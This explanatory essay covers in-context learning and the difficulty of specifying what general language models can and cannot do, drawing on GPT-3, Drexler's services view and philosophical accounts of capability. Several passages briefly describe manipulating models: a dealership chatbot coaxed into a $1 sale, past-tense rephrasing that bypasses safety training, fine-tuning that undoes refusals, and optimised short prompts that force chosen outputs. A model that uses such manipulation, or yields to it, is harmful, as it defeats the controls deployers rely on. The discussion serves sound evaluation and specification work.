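# In-context learning and the problem of specifying what a general AI model can do

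## What is in-context learning, and why does it trouble anyone who writes a specification?

In-context learning is an AI model's ability to adapt to a task from instructions, examples or feedback that a user gives it, without further training. It lets one chatbot translate a letter and then play a word game that the user has just invented. It also makes it hard to specify in advance what the model can do, since the task may not exist until the user types it.

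A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. It computes these probabilities using its weights, which are numbers set during training that stay fixed while people use the model. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model learns to predict enormous quantities of text or other data. Fine-tuning usually follows, and changes the weights further to improve performance on chosen tasks. After that, a user steers the model mainly through the prompt, which is all the text or other input the model receives before it answers. The prompt and answer together must fit into the context window, the maximum amount of input and output, counted in tokens, that the model can take into account at once.

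Suppose a small archive files its letters under a code of its own. The archivist can put the rule into words: write the first three letters of the surname in capitals, then a slash, then the last two digits of the year. If the prompt goes on with "Tom Hargreaves, 2015", the model should answer HAR/15. Or the archivist can leave the rule out and type three finished cases and an unfinished one:

> Maria Ortega, 1987 → ORT/87
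> Paul Lindqvist, 2004 → LIN/04
> Aisha Bello, 1999 → BEL/99
> Tom Hargreaves, 2015 →

A capable model again writes HAR/15, because that is the likeliest way for the pattern to continue. Nobody trained it on this archive's code, and none of its weights has moved. Give it a fresh prompt without the rule or the examples and the code is gone. Another archive could send the same model the reverse rule, year first, and get that instead. (Neither version of the prompt settles what to do with a letter from Ana de Souza, a kind of gap that matters a good deal for specifications.)

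Most theoretical work on in-context learning deals with prompts made of worked examples. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024) argue in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* that this is too narrow. They hold that training on sequences will produce some form of in-context learning wherever an ideal predictor that sees the whole sequence so far makes smaller errors on average than an ideal predictor that sees only the current item and its position. By this criterion, working out what "it" refers to in a sentence about a trophy and a suitcase is a simple case of in-context learning. The effect of a role also counts. In one experiment, introducing a translation as the work of a masterful French translator gave better results than a simple prompt with examples. On this view, almost anything in the prompt can convey a task to the model, including text that nobody meant as an instruction.

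### GPT-3 and the prompt as a task description

The technique became widely known through GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights that OpenAI presented in 2020. Until then, the usual way to get a language model to do a task well was to fine-tune it for that task on thousands of labelled examples, sometimes hundreds of thousands. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) left the weights unchanged and put the task in the prompt. They called the test "zero-shot" if the prompt held only an instruction, "one-shot" if it added a single example, and "few-shot" if it held as many examples as would fit, typically 10 to 100. The limit was GPT-3's context window of 2,048 tokens, or about 1,400 words.

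OpenAI's researchers tested GPT-3 partly on puzzles that they thought unlikely to appear in its training data. In one, they inserted a random punctuation mark or space between all the letters of a word, so that "succession" became "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n", and asked for the original word. GPT-3 got 8.26% right from the instruction alone, 45.4% after one example and 67.2% after a hundred. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, its score rose only from 64.3% with no examples to 68.0% with one and 71.2% with more. That is roughly what one would expect if the answers are already in the model's weights and the examples mostly show the format.

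In another puzzle, GPT-3 had to reverse the spelling of words, and its accuracy stayed below 1% however many examples it was given. To a person, removing stray symbols from a word and reversing it seem about equally hard. It is hard to see how an engineer could have predicted the difference from GPT-3's full design. Brown and colleagues discovered it by testing the model. They took the jump in accuracy on the symbol puzzle as a sign that the model had learned the task on the spot, though they could not rule out similar puzzles in the training data.

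GPT-3 is now a historical model, and even in 2020 its few-shot scores often fell short of those of fine-tuned systems, but the practice of giving a model its task in the prompt has lasted. Brown and colleagues described the prompt as "a form of task specification". This creates a difficulty, because elsewhere in engineering people write the specification before they build the system.

### What a specification does for an ordinary component

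*Specifications* (Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues, 2024) defines a specification as a precise description of a component's expected behaviour, inputs and outputs. It has two parts. The statement specification describes what the component or task should accomplish, and the solution specification describes how to check that it did. For a radio, the circuit diagram is the statement specification, and the voltages and currents a technician should measure at various points are the solution specification. Occasionally one line serves as both. The task "solve x³ − x = 0" specifies what to find, and anyone can check an answer by putting it back into the equation.

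With such a document, a buyer can test whether a part works, and a mechanic can find out why it doesn't. A manufacturer can split a car among many suppliers and use the same wheel in several models. Some functions can also reasonably run unsupervised. Early car makers lacked most of these benefits. Stoica and colleagues recall that a door from one Ford Model K would not fit another without adjustment.

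AI safety researchers want the same order of work for AI. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists specification, which defines the system's purpose, before design, and verification, which checks that the system works as specified, after design. Verification in this sense is impossible without a specification.

Specifications of ordinary parts can also safely leave a great deal out, because readers can infer what a part cannot do from what it is and how it is built. A fuel pump's data sheet does not need to state that the pump cannot translate Portuguese. Readers of a data sheet for a general language model cannot make such inferences. They cannot tell from the network's construction that it will fail at reversing words, or that it will manage a filing code that an archivist made up this morning.

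Stoica and colleagues trace the difficulty to the ambiguity of natural language and the generality of language models. In their example of ambiguity, a user asks how long it takes to get from Venice to Paris, meaning a drive from Venice in California to Paris in Texas, and the system gives the flight time from Italy to France. The system could have asked which cities she meant, or stated its assumptions so that she could correct them. Generality is harder to deal with, because the person who writes the prompt is writing the statement specification, and does so after the developer has shipped the product. A capability specification, which states what a system can and cannot do and under what conditions, is supposed to come before use. If each new prompt may define a new task, the capability specification has to cover tasks that nobody has thought of yet.

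### Services with bounded tasks

One way to avoid the problem would be to build AI systems that are more like fuel pumps. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that AI was heading that way anyway. He proposed thinking about advanced AI in terms of services, which he defined as "tasks performed to serve a client", rather than as a single agent with its own goals, as much earlier writing had done. He treated general intelligence as something that a large and growing collection of services provides together, including the service of developing new ones.

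Drexler's favourite example was translation. A translation system takes in a text, puts out a text, and is done. It may need wide knowledge to do this well, since a chemistry textbook is hard to translate without some chemistry, but developers train and score it only on translation. Drexler argued that this limits what the system can do, because unrelated abilities take up computing power and a developer who optimises for both quality and cost will eliminate them. He therefore predicted that an efficient translation system "will never plan a vehicle path".

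This picture is attractive to anyone who writes specifications. Drexler accepted that neural networks are opaque and may stay so. He saw no need to formally define what it means to translate, because the training data, scoring rule and resource limits would implicitly set the scope of the task. The edges of a system's competence might be fuzzy, but abilities far from its task would be "reliably absent", so a reader of the specification could again infer what the system can't do, as with the pump.

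The argument assumes that developers build each system for its task and must spend extra resources on any ability the task does not need. It also assumes that learning happens during development. Drexler pointed out that developers can use learning algorithms to produce systems that do not themselves contain those algorithms, so the deployed product only uses competence it already has. In-context learning undercuts this second assumption fairly directly, because a deployed model's weights are fixed and it still learns the archivist's code.

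### The foundation-model objection and Drexler's reply

The first assumption ran into trouble almost at once. Drexler's report came out shortly before GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, and did not discuss foundation models, the large models that developers train once on very broad data and then adapt to many uses. Critics have since objected that this omission matters, mainly because of cost. Suppose training a good system from scratch costs 100 units per task, while a general model costs 500 units and each adaptation of it costs 1. For a thousand tasks, the separate systems cost 100,000 units and the adapted ones 1,500. With numbers anything like these, hardly anyone will train a translator from scratch. They will adapt a general model to translation, and the resulting product may well be able to plan a vehicle's path, because the underlying network learned about roads and maps too.

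Cost can also favor a specialized model. A large general model is expensive to run, so a firm that translates millions of pages has a reason to move the work to a smaller model that does little besides translate. Drexler's prediction was about efficient systems, and it could still come true for a model of that kind.

In *Orchestrating Intelligence*, Drexler (2025) concedes part of the objection, admitting that he had "no idea of the potential strength and generality of LLMs" (large language models). He maintains that the broader picture still holds, because general capabilities can support focused roles. A hospital can fine-tune a general model for cardiology, or a firm can prompt it to do one job, and the client gets a service with a definite task much as before. Generality then becomes another specialised role, in which a large model works out what the client wants, divides up the job and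 passes the pieces to narrower systems. One of his examples is Biomni, a Stanford research system in which a language model directs 150 specialised biomedical tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases.

Drexler also expects economics to favour specialist models in the end. The computing needed for training grows roughly with the number of weights times the number of training tokens. Developers do best to increase both in proportion, so the computing needed rises with the square of the model's size. Training one model with 500 billion weights would therefore take as much computing as training 10,000 models with 5 billion each. This estimate leaves out the cost of finding experts and good data for 10,000 specialities, which he regards as the main reason specialisation has been slow so far.

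If Drexler is right, some parts of future AI systems may be narrow enough to specify in the old way. But small models aren't necessarily narrow. *Orchestrating Intelligence* mentions Qwen3-8B as one of the strong small models, and it is a language model that handles both coding and mathematics. The coordinating model has to stay general because it must be able to interpret whatever a client asks for. Drexler also warns that new combinations of well-understood parts can create risks of their own, so data sheets for the individual parts would not be enough to specify the whole system.

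The reply seems largely right about how organisations use general models, but it gives a specification less to rely on than the 2019 claim did. That claim was that a translation system would be unable to plan a route. The later claim is that somebody has given a general model the job of translating, and such a model may also be able to plan routes. The failures that Stoica and colleagues collected include a Chevrolet customer-service chatbot that agreed to sell a customer a late-model car for $1, despite its focused role. They suggest specifying what counts as a valid offer, for instance by setting a minimum price, and monitoring the chatbot's offers. A dealer would be wise to do this, but a minimum price doesn't show what else a customer could get the chatbot to do. A focused role limits what people are supposed to ask of a model, but it may not show what the model can do.

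## What does it mean to say that a model can do something?

We know the Chevrolet chatbot could agree to sell a car for a dollar because a customer got it to. People usually conclude that a language model can do something if some way of asking it works. That is a reasonable start, but it leaves open how often the model has to succeed, how much help the request may contain, and how many tries the model gets.

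### A definition with its limits stated

A stricter version runs as follows. A model M can do a task T if there is some prompt p, at most n tokens long, with which M succeeds on at least a share θ of fresh instances of T while staying within a budget b. In symbols:

> ∃p, |p| ≤ n : Pr[M(p, x) succeeds within b] ≥ θ, for x drawn afresh from T

An instance x is a single case of the task, such as one letter to file. The prompt p is the part of the input that stays the same from one instance to the next, and M(p, x) is the model's output when given both. An instance is fresh if it played no part in training the model or in choosing p. The budget limits output length, attempts, tools and money. Prompt length is also a limit of this kind, but it has its own symbol because so much depends on it. A task that passes is a prompt-reachable capability of the model.

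A well-known experiment illustrates the definition. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) tested text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model descended from GPT-3, on MultiArith, a benchmark of arithmetic word problems that take several steps to solve. When the researchers asked for the answer straight away, the model got 17.7% right. They then began its answer with the sentence "Let's think step by step." The model continued by writing out its working. The researchers gave it back the question and the working, followed by "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and it got 78.7% right. On GSM8K, a harder set of mathematics problems, the same sentence raised its score from 10.4% to 40.7%.

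The working is an example of a chain of thought, which is intermediate text that a model writes and then reads back on its way to an answer. The weights were the same throughout, and so was the added sentence, which therefore contained no information about any particular problem. Kojima and colleagues also tried other additions, some of them deliberately useless:

| Added to the question | Correct on MultiArith |
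|---|---|
| Only a request for the answer | 17.7% |
| "Abrakadabra!" | 15.5% |
| "Don't think. Just feel." | 18.8% |
| "Let's think" | 57.5% |
| "Let's think step by step." | 78.7% |
| Eight solved problems, without working | 33.8% |
| Eight solved problems, with working | 93.0% |

Whether text-davinci-002 "can do" MultiArith depends on θ and n. It can if θ is 75% and n allows a one-sentence prompt. If θ is 90%, only the last prompt in the table is good enough, so n must allow eight worked solutions. Raising θ can only remove capabilities, while raising n can only add them, because the shorter prompts remain available.

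The number of tokens and attempts the model is allowed matters just as much. If its output had been limited to one token, the model would have had no room for its working, and the step-by-step sentence would have been useless. More attempts can also help. PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights, scored 66.1% on MultiArith with the step-by-step sentence, and 89.0% when the researchers sampled several chains of thought and took the most common answer.

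The remaining letters also involve choices. To fix T, an evaluator has to decide where the instances come from and what counts as success. StrategyQA is a set of yes-or-no questions, so random guessing would score about 50%. Without any chain of thought, text-davinci-002 scored 12.7% with one phrase for extracting the answer and 54.3% with another. The lower score presumably reflects the format of the answers more than the model's knowledge, and the higher one is barely better than guessing. *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that small changes in prompting and scoring can dramatically change the same model's results.

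We also have to settle what M refers to. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, identify a language model with its architecture and weights, and treat everything around it as part of the test conditions. Suppose a developer adds a filter that catches every piece of hate speech before the user sees it. The model can still write hate speech, even though the product can't deliver it. A specification has to make clear whether it describes the model or the product.

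### Why absence is so much harder to show

The definition begins with "there is some prompt", so one successful prompt is enough to establish a capability. Showing that a model lacks a capability requires ruling out every prompt within the limit. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token prompts, far too many to test. People experimenting with GPT-3 in 2020 already had a maxim that sampling from a model can prove it has some knowledge, but can't prove it lacks it.

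A few months after the step-by-step result, *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022) described APE, a program that searches for better prompts automatically. Kojima and colleagues had compared sixteen phrases, and the best got text-davinci-002 to 78.7% on MultiArith. APE raised the score to 82.0% with a wordier sentence that also mentioned making sure of the right answer. The sixteen phrases had therefore not established the highest score this model could reach with a single added sentence. Similarly, GPT-3's failure to reverse words with the prompts OpenAI's researchers tried is good evidence that the task was hard for GPT-3, but it does not prove that no prompt would have worked.

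An evaluator also can't reuse a fixed list of good prompts on each new model. Telling a model to "think step by step" quadrupled a score in 2022, but OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices* advises against giving that instruction to the company's reasoning models, which are trained to think for longer before answering. The instruction is unnecessary for them and can sometimes make the results worse. For the later GPT-5.5, OpenAI recommends describing the desired outcome and leaving out step-by-step guidance unless the exact path matters.

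Some failures come from the test itself. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) discusses two ways of testing a model's grammar, which are asking it whether a sentence is grammatical and looking at the probabilities it assigns to sentences. The two give different results, which suggests that answering the explicit question takes more than knowing the grammar, just as infants can fail a test of what they know because they have poor motor control. Fine-tuning and more persistent prompting can make it more credible that a model lacks an ability, but they can't prove it.

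Showing that a model has a capability is easier than showing that it lacks one, but a high score can still mislead. Suppose an evaluator tries 1,000 prompts on the same 20 problems, and each prompt has a true success rate of 50%. About six of them will score 80% or better by luck. If the evaluator reports only the best score, the apparent capability is an artefact of the search. This is one reason why the definition requires fresh instances. A prompt found by searching must also succeed on problems that the search didn't use.

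### When the prompt's author does the work

A model can also give a correct answer without showing that it can do the task. In an example from Harding and Sharadin, a user tells a model to output 57 whatever it is asked, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model answers 57, which is correct, but it has only followed an instruction, and the user did the addition.

Testing on fresh instances easily exposes this case, because the model will still answer 57 when asked for 24 + 34 with the same prompt. But the prompt could instead contain a table of all 8,100 (90 × 90) sums of two two-digit numbers. At about eight tokens a line, the table would take up some 65,000 tokens, which is far too many for GPT-3's context window but fits easily in the million-token windows of several current models. No instance would then be fresh, because the prompt would already contain every possible question with its answer,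 and a model that can only find a line and copy it would score 100%.

A limit on n blocks this trick when a task has far more possible instances than the prompt has room for. The table for three-digit numbers would have 810,000 lines and need about 6.5 million tokens. For a task with only a few dozen possible questions, the limit would have to be very tight, and it would also exclude long prompts that don't use the trick. On the puzzle with the stray symbols, an evaluator who allowed only enough tokens for one example would have missed much of what GPT-3 could do with a hundred.

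It is less clear what to say when the prompt supplies a method. The archivist's prompt contained the whole rule for the filing code, so the model deserves some credit for applying the rule to Tom Hargreaves, but the credit for the rule itself belongs to the archivist. It makes sense to include whatever the prompt provided in the description of the task. Here, a fair description is that the model applies a filing rule stated in the prompt. If a specification said instead that the model knows the archive's filing code, a buyer would wrongly expect it to use the code in a new chat without being given the rule.

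Fresh instances also protect against answers remembered from training. Harding and Sharadin mention evidence that GPT-4 had largely memorised a published set of cause-and-effect pairs, so a high score on those pairs doesn't show much about causal reasoning. New pairs would have exposed the problem, but they would not expose a shortcut that works on new instances too. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, did well at judging whether one sentence follows from another, but much of its success came from crude rules, such as saying yes when the two sentences shared enough words. More examples from the original source would not have revealed this, because the rules worked on examples from that source. BERT's performance fell when researchers wrote examples for which the rules gave the wrong answer.

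### One prompt for every instance, or one for each

"Let's think step by step" was the same for every problem. The picture changes completely if the user may choose a different prompt for each instance, which in the formula amounts to moving one symbol:

> Pr[∃p, |p| ≤ n : M(p, x) succeeds within b] ≥ θ, for x drawn afresh from T

In this version, whoever chooses the prompt sees the instance first and may know the answer. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, show how little this requires of a model. They borrow the reachable set from control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how to steer a system with its inputs. For a given text, the reachable set contains every output that some added prompt can produce. They call a model k-ε controllable on a set of texts and target outputs if a prompt of at most k tokens can reach the target in all but a fraction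 ε of cases.

Bhargava and colleagues took passages from Wikipedia and used an optimisation program to search for a few tokens that, placed in front of each passage, would make a chosen token the model's most likely next token. They tested three open models, the largest with 40 billion weights. With ten tokens or fewer, the program could make the model produce the token that really came next at least 97% of the time. At least 85% of the time, it could do the same for any of the 75 tokens the model had rated most likely. Sometimes four tokens or fewer were enough to turn one of the least likely tokens into the most likely.

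Short prompts can steer a model to many different words, but this does not show that the model can work out which word is right. The optimisation program was given the target word and chose a prompt that encoded it. A single token from a vocabulary of 50,000 can carry more than 15 bits of information, and the answer to a yes-or-no question needs only one. If the prompt may be chosen separately for each instance, almost any task with short answers will therefore count as a capability.

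Ordinary users do something similar by accident when they reply "are you sure?" only to wrong answers, because they are using their own knowledge to choose a different prompt for each instance. Giving the same reply after every answer would be a fair test. A looser standard that allows the prompt to vary in this way is far too generous for saying what a model can do, but it is appropriate when the worry is that an attacker may extract one particular output, since it then makes no difference who supplied the ideas.

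### Success when the model "tries"

Harding and Sharadin think the existential definition, which they call the "orthodox analysis", has a deeper problem. They suggest that most machine-learning researchers work with something like it, but object that a model can succeed reliably by coincidence. They imagine a man called Kevin who sorts Ming vases from forgeries without a mistake, but only because he has seen them all before and remembers the labels. Kevin is good at recognising vases, but it doesn't follow that he can detect a forgery.

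On their own account, a model has a capability if, under some set of conditions, it would reliably succeed when it "tried". They put "tried" in quotation marks because they are not claiming that a language model has intentions. An output counts as a try at a task if the best explanation of the output is that it is directed at the task. They test this by changing the input and checking how the output responds. If the model is adding, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24, and should stay the same when "what is 23 + 34?" becomes "what is the sum of 23 and 34?". The model that always says 57 fails when the number changes. A model told to pick a random number between 50 and 60 will probably fail when the question is reworded, even if it happened to say 57 the first time.

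An evaluator who follows their protocol asks the model many questions under several sets of conditions, discards the outputs where the model did not try, and calculates the success rate on the rest. In the notation above, Pr[success | the model tries] now has to reach θ, instead of Pr[success].

This explains refusals neatly. Suppose a developer has trained a model to decline requests for hate speech, and it declines nine times out of ten under every prompt anyone can devise. Under the existential definition, with θ at 80%, the model cannot write hate speech. Harding and Sharadin would say that it can but mostly doesn't try, which fits the fact that a little fine-tuning often undoes such training. They also explain prompting methods this way: worked examples help partly by getting the model to try the right task, whereas a chain of thought makes success more likely once it is trying. The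 two accounts can agree about text-davinci-002 on MultiArith, since both depend on how a model performs under the conditions that suit it best.

A model that never tries is a problem for conditional theories of ability. If the training against hate speech worked perfectly, no prompt could get the model to attempt it, and most people would say that it had lost the ability. But "if it tried, it would succeed" may still be true, and the protocol has no outputs to count, because the evaluator has discarded them all. Roderick Chisholm and Keith Lehrer raised this problem for human abilities in the 1960s. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge it, and doubt whether the conditional even has a definite truth value for a language model.

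They offer a repair, taken from work by Mandelkern and colleagues on human abilities. The model would have the capability only if some action is practically available to it and it would produce hate speech by trying that action. Availability depends on how probable the model's outputs make the action. Kittle (2023), in *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals*, argues that the theory of Mandelkern and colleagues still faces the old objection. If that is right, the repair is in doubt for models too. The repair also brings back much of what the conditional was supposed to replace, because the evaluator again has to find out what the model is likely to do under some prompt.

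The test has a more practical problem even when the model tries some of the time. A model may guess at questions that are too hard for it, and its guesses may change whenever the question is reworded. The test does not count those outputs as tries, so they are left out of the success rate. A model that adds small numbers correctly and guesses at large ones could end up with a perfect score. Harding and Sharadin warn against relying on results where the model tried only a narrow range of questions. An evaluator who uses their protocol should at least publish the share of outputs discarded, since a reported success rate of 95% would be lower if discarded failures were counted. Harding and Sharadin also accept that the test does not suit every task, such as translation, where almost any change to the input is relevant.

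The table of 8,100 sums shows how the two accounts differ. Suppose that a model given the table answers every two-digit question correctly. If n is 100,000, the model can add two-digit numbers under the existential definition. Its answers also seem to pass Harding and Sharadin's test, because they change with the numbers and stay the same when the question is reworded. But suppose one line of the table is changed to 23 + 34 = 58. A model that was adding would still answer 57, because the question is the same. If it answers 58, it was copying. Its outputs then don't count as attempts at addition under Harding and Sharadin's test, so the evaluator has no evidence that the model can add. This is surely the better verdict, and it doesn't depend on choosing n well.

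Harding and Sharadin, however, allow only changes that could occur where the model will be used. If a company ships the table with its product and the table is always correct, the altered line never occurs, and the product has what they call a deployment-specific ability. Similarly, Kevin could earn his living at an auction house that handles only vases he has memorised. The product is good enough for a customer who needs two-digit sums. The existential definition also gives that customer an acceptable answer, as long as the specification includes the prompt next to the score, so that anyone who deletes the table knows the score no longer applies.

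## Why would no fixed list of capabilities be complete?

One natural format for a capability specification is a long list, in which each line gives a task, a prompt, a budget and a score. The case against ever completing such a list runs roughly as follows:

1. A prompt can define a task for a general model.
2. Prompts can define more tasks than anyone could list, including tasks that nobody has thought of yet.
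3. The model can perform an unknown share of these tasks.
4. Therefore, a list of capabilities fixed at release is incomplete.

Premise 1 is empirical. Most software can't do anything useful with a task described in English. A spam filter given the archivist's filing rule would only classify it as spam or not spam. General models attempt the task described, and they don't always need instructions or worked examples. Lampinen and colleagues mention that a set of problems without solutions can improve a model's performance, and that language models can continue a series of numbers about as well as models built for that purpose.

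Premise 2 follows mostly from counting. Even GPT-3's small context window could hold any of about 10⁹⁶⁰⁰ different prompts. Most of these are gibberish, and many of the others define the same task in different words, but combining simple operations quickly produces a large number of sensible tasks. Twenty operations on a text, such as reversing the order of the words or deleting the vowels, give 3.2 million different sequences of five. The number of possible tasks is finite because the context window is, but people will only ever think of a tiny fraction of them.

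Premise 3 is also empirical, and the argument depends on it, because if a model could do whatever any prompt described, its specification could simply say so. Real models can do only some of what prompts describe. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, report a test in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had to reverse the order of the words in a sentence, capitalise each word and replace "dog" with "cat". It reversed and capitalised the words but did not replace "dog". All three steps look easy, but a reader could not have predicted this result from a list that credited GPT-4o with each of them.

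Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow. If nobody knows which tasks a model can perform, then nobody can know that a list is complete, but a developer might still have written a complete one by luck. Showing that the list is incomplete also requires showing that the model can perform tasks the list doesn't cover. That is easy if every task needs its own line, but much harder if a line can state a general rule.

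### Where the argument comes from

The idea dates from the first years after GPT-3. In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) gave foundation models their name and wrote of their "unmapped capabilities". In-context learning was one of their main examples, because nobody had specifically trained GPT-3 for it or expected it to appear. They add that the usual tests, which score a model on one task after another, offered no clear way to discover it, and that people apparently had to interact with the model directly to find it. A list based on earlier models would therefore have missed in-context learning, which is also what makes such lists so hard to finish.

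They concluded that a model is hard to evaluate when it acquires skills that nobody anticipated, because evaluators need to know in advance what they are testing for. They also concluded that a model is hard to document, because developers can adapt it to many applications.

A year later, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic noted in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) that a model's average error in predicting text falls smoothly as developers add weights, data and computing power. A company can therefore estimate how much better its next model will be overall before paying to train it, but it can't estimate the model's specific capabilities in the same way. The researchers suggested that even after training, a model's creators and users may be unaware of most of its capabilities, since some only show up when an input calls for them.

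One of their examples was AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game whose makers had fine-tuned GPT-3. Players found that with the right inputs they could get it to discuss any topic, which gave them indirect access to GPT-3's full range of capabilities. The researchers also tested whether language models could predict if a defendant would commit another crime within two years, a task they thought no language model should perform. They used records of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and prompts from an earlier study of human judgement. The largest model, with 52 billion weights, was right 63% of the time, compared with 66% for COMPAS, a risk-scoring tool built for this purpose. When the prompt included race, the model's rate of false alarms was 2.21 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, compared with 1.92 times for COMPAS.

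This shows that a model can have an ability that its developers never planned and that no one would have put on a list. It is weaker evidence that most capabilities are unknown, since we can't infer from one discovery how many others remain. The ability was also modest, and requiring a success rate of 65% would have ruled it out.

More recent versions of the argument often start by comparing general models with older systems. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers test a system built for one decision, such as screening tenants. They know what kind of input it will receive, and they can hold back some cases with known outcomes and count how often the system gets them right. This gives the test an obvious target and a definite scope, which a test of a general model trained to predict the next token lacks.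 *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which deals with policing, adds that open-ended outputs often have no settled standard of correctness. A longer list wouldn't help with that, because listing a capability means little until someone has decided what counts as success.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an assessment by a large group of experts, listed the lack of a comprehensive, up-to-date index of AI capabilities among the main gaps in the evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that testing before release cannot anticipate every way a model may fail, because people use models in such diverse ways. In one of its examples, rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense was enough to bypass a model's safety training. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* likewise treats the worst behaviour that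 testers find as only a lower bound on the harm a model could do. These claims about what testers can find out are weaker than the claim that every list is incomplete, but they are better supported.

### The substitution-alphabet example

Suppose a user types the letters of the alphabet in keyboard order, QWERTYUIOPASDFGHJKLZXCVBNM, and asks a model to write words with A replaced by Q, B by W, C by E and so on. "Archive" becomes QKEIOCT. If the user swaps the first two letters of the sequence, A becomes W, and the correct answer is WKEIOCT. Each ordering of the letters can count as a separate task.

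The alphabet can be ordered in 26! ways, or about 4 × 10²⁶, because there are 26 choices for the first letter, 25 for the second and so on. A computer printing a billion orderings every second would need almost 13 billion years to finish. Nearly all of them must also be absent from the model's training data. Even 100 trillion tokens of text containing only these orderings, at one token per letter, would include only about one in every 100 trillion of them. If a model can apply even a trillionth of the orderings, it has some 400 trillion capabilities, far too many to list individually.

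Yet a single line covers them all: "applies a substitution alphabet given in the prompt". An evaluator can test that line without going through the alphabets one by one. It is enough to draw them at random, as *Can Transformers Break Encryption Schemes via In-Context Learning?* does in its 2025 experiments on a small network that learns to decode such ciphers. If a model handles 300 random alphabets without a mistake, the evaluator can be 95% confident that it would fail on no more than about 1% of the total. (That would still leave room for 4 × 10²⁴ failures, and the test gives no hint of which alphabets they might be.)

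The number of tasks depends partly on how the text is divided between the prompt p and the instance x in the notation M(p, x). If the alphabet is part of p and x is only the word to be encoded, there are 4 × 10²⁶ tasks. If x contains both the alphabet and the word, and p contains only the instruction to apply the alphabet, there is one task with a great many instances. The model receives the same text and gives the same answers either way, so it makes little sense to ask how many tasks it can do before deciding what to count as one task.

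The same choice affects whether a task counts as new. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that a task unfamiliar to the user can still closely resemble material from pretraining. For example, a particular alphabet is almost certainly new to the model, even though letter-substitution puzzles are not. How far pretraining limits what a prompt can add is a separate question.

The general line also needs careful wording, because a user might assume that a model that can apply an alphabet can also work one out. In *RASHID*, Bafna, Shim and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this by scrambling the letters of ten languages, including French and Turkish, and presenting the results as languages the model had never seen. They gave GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from late 2025, word meanings, three sample translations and notes on grammar. These materials helped it translate into English,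 but even with all of them, an automated judge gave only 11.9% of its translations anything better than the worst possible grade. For translations from English into the scrambled languages, the figure was 1%. In a separate check, models failed to undo the scrambling even with step-by-step instructions.

Models can partly work out substitutions, however. In *ICL CIPHERS*, Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025) swapped words for unrelated ones in product reviews and asked small open models whether each review was positive. With 50 labelled examples in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B was right 82.6% of the time when each swapped word always had the same replacement, and 72.5% when the replacements were random. Only the consistent swaps followed a rule the model could learn, and it seems to have learned part of it. Newer models may do much better on both tests, but nobody could have predicted any of these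 figures from the line about applying an alphabet.

### The calculator reply

A large number of possible tasks is not enough to show that no list of capabilities could be complete, because one general line can cover many tasks. A pocket calculator with an eight-digit display accepts 10¹⁶ different pairs of whole numbers to add, and no one has tried more than a minute fraction of them. Its manual covers them all in two sentences, one on adding numbers of up to eight digits and one on what happens when the answer is too long for the display. The data sheet for a general model could perhaps work in the same way, with a few hundred rules instead of a handful.

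But the calculator's manufacturer knows the rule before testing anything. Its engineers designed a circuit that adds one column of digits and passes the carry to the next. If the circuit is right for every possible column and carry, it is right for all 10¹⁶ sums, so testing only has to confirm that the factory built it correctly. Engineers do make mistakes, and Intel's 1993 Pentium processor got some divisions wrong because entries were missing from a table in the chip. But once engineers had found the fault, they could work out from the design which divisions were at risk.

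Test results don't fully specify even a language model's ability to add. Ganguli and colleagues report that versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion weights got three-digit sums right less than 1% of the time. The version with 13 billion weights managed 8%, and the one with 175 billion managed 80%. These networks differed mainly in size, and nobody had designed any of them to add. The 80% figure summarizes the largest model's test results, but it doesn't show which sums the model will get wrong or how well it adds four-digit numbers. Engineers can't yet fill these gaps by examining the model's inner workings. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a particular output, and their methods for explaining how a model works internally depend on major simplifying assumptions.

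A defender of the calculator reply can point out that people often rely on rules inferred from tests. Doctors prescribe drugs whose workings they only partly understand, because the drugs did well in trials. That seems right, and it means a general model can have a useful specification even if nobody can derive it from the design. But the specification will be fallible, and only as good as the match between the tests and the eventual use.

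This defence works better for what a model can do than for what it can't. The design of a calculator or a fuel pump rules out anything the manual doesn't mention. The line about substitution alphabets might be true without exception and still leave open what else the model can do. A few hundred well-tested lines like it would have the same problem.

### Size, description and boundary

The discussion so far has involved three claims about the set of tasks a model can perform. They are easy to confuse because they all make the set sound unmanageable.

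| Claim about the set of tasks | Pocket calculator | General model |
|---|---|---|
| It is very large | True | True |
| It has no short description | False | Unknown |
| Nobody knows where its boundary lies | False | True at present |

The size of the set rules out a list with one line per task, and nothing more.

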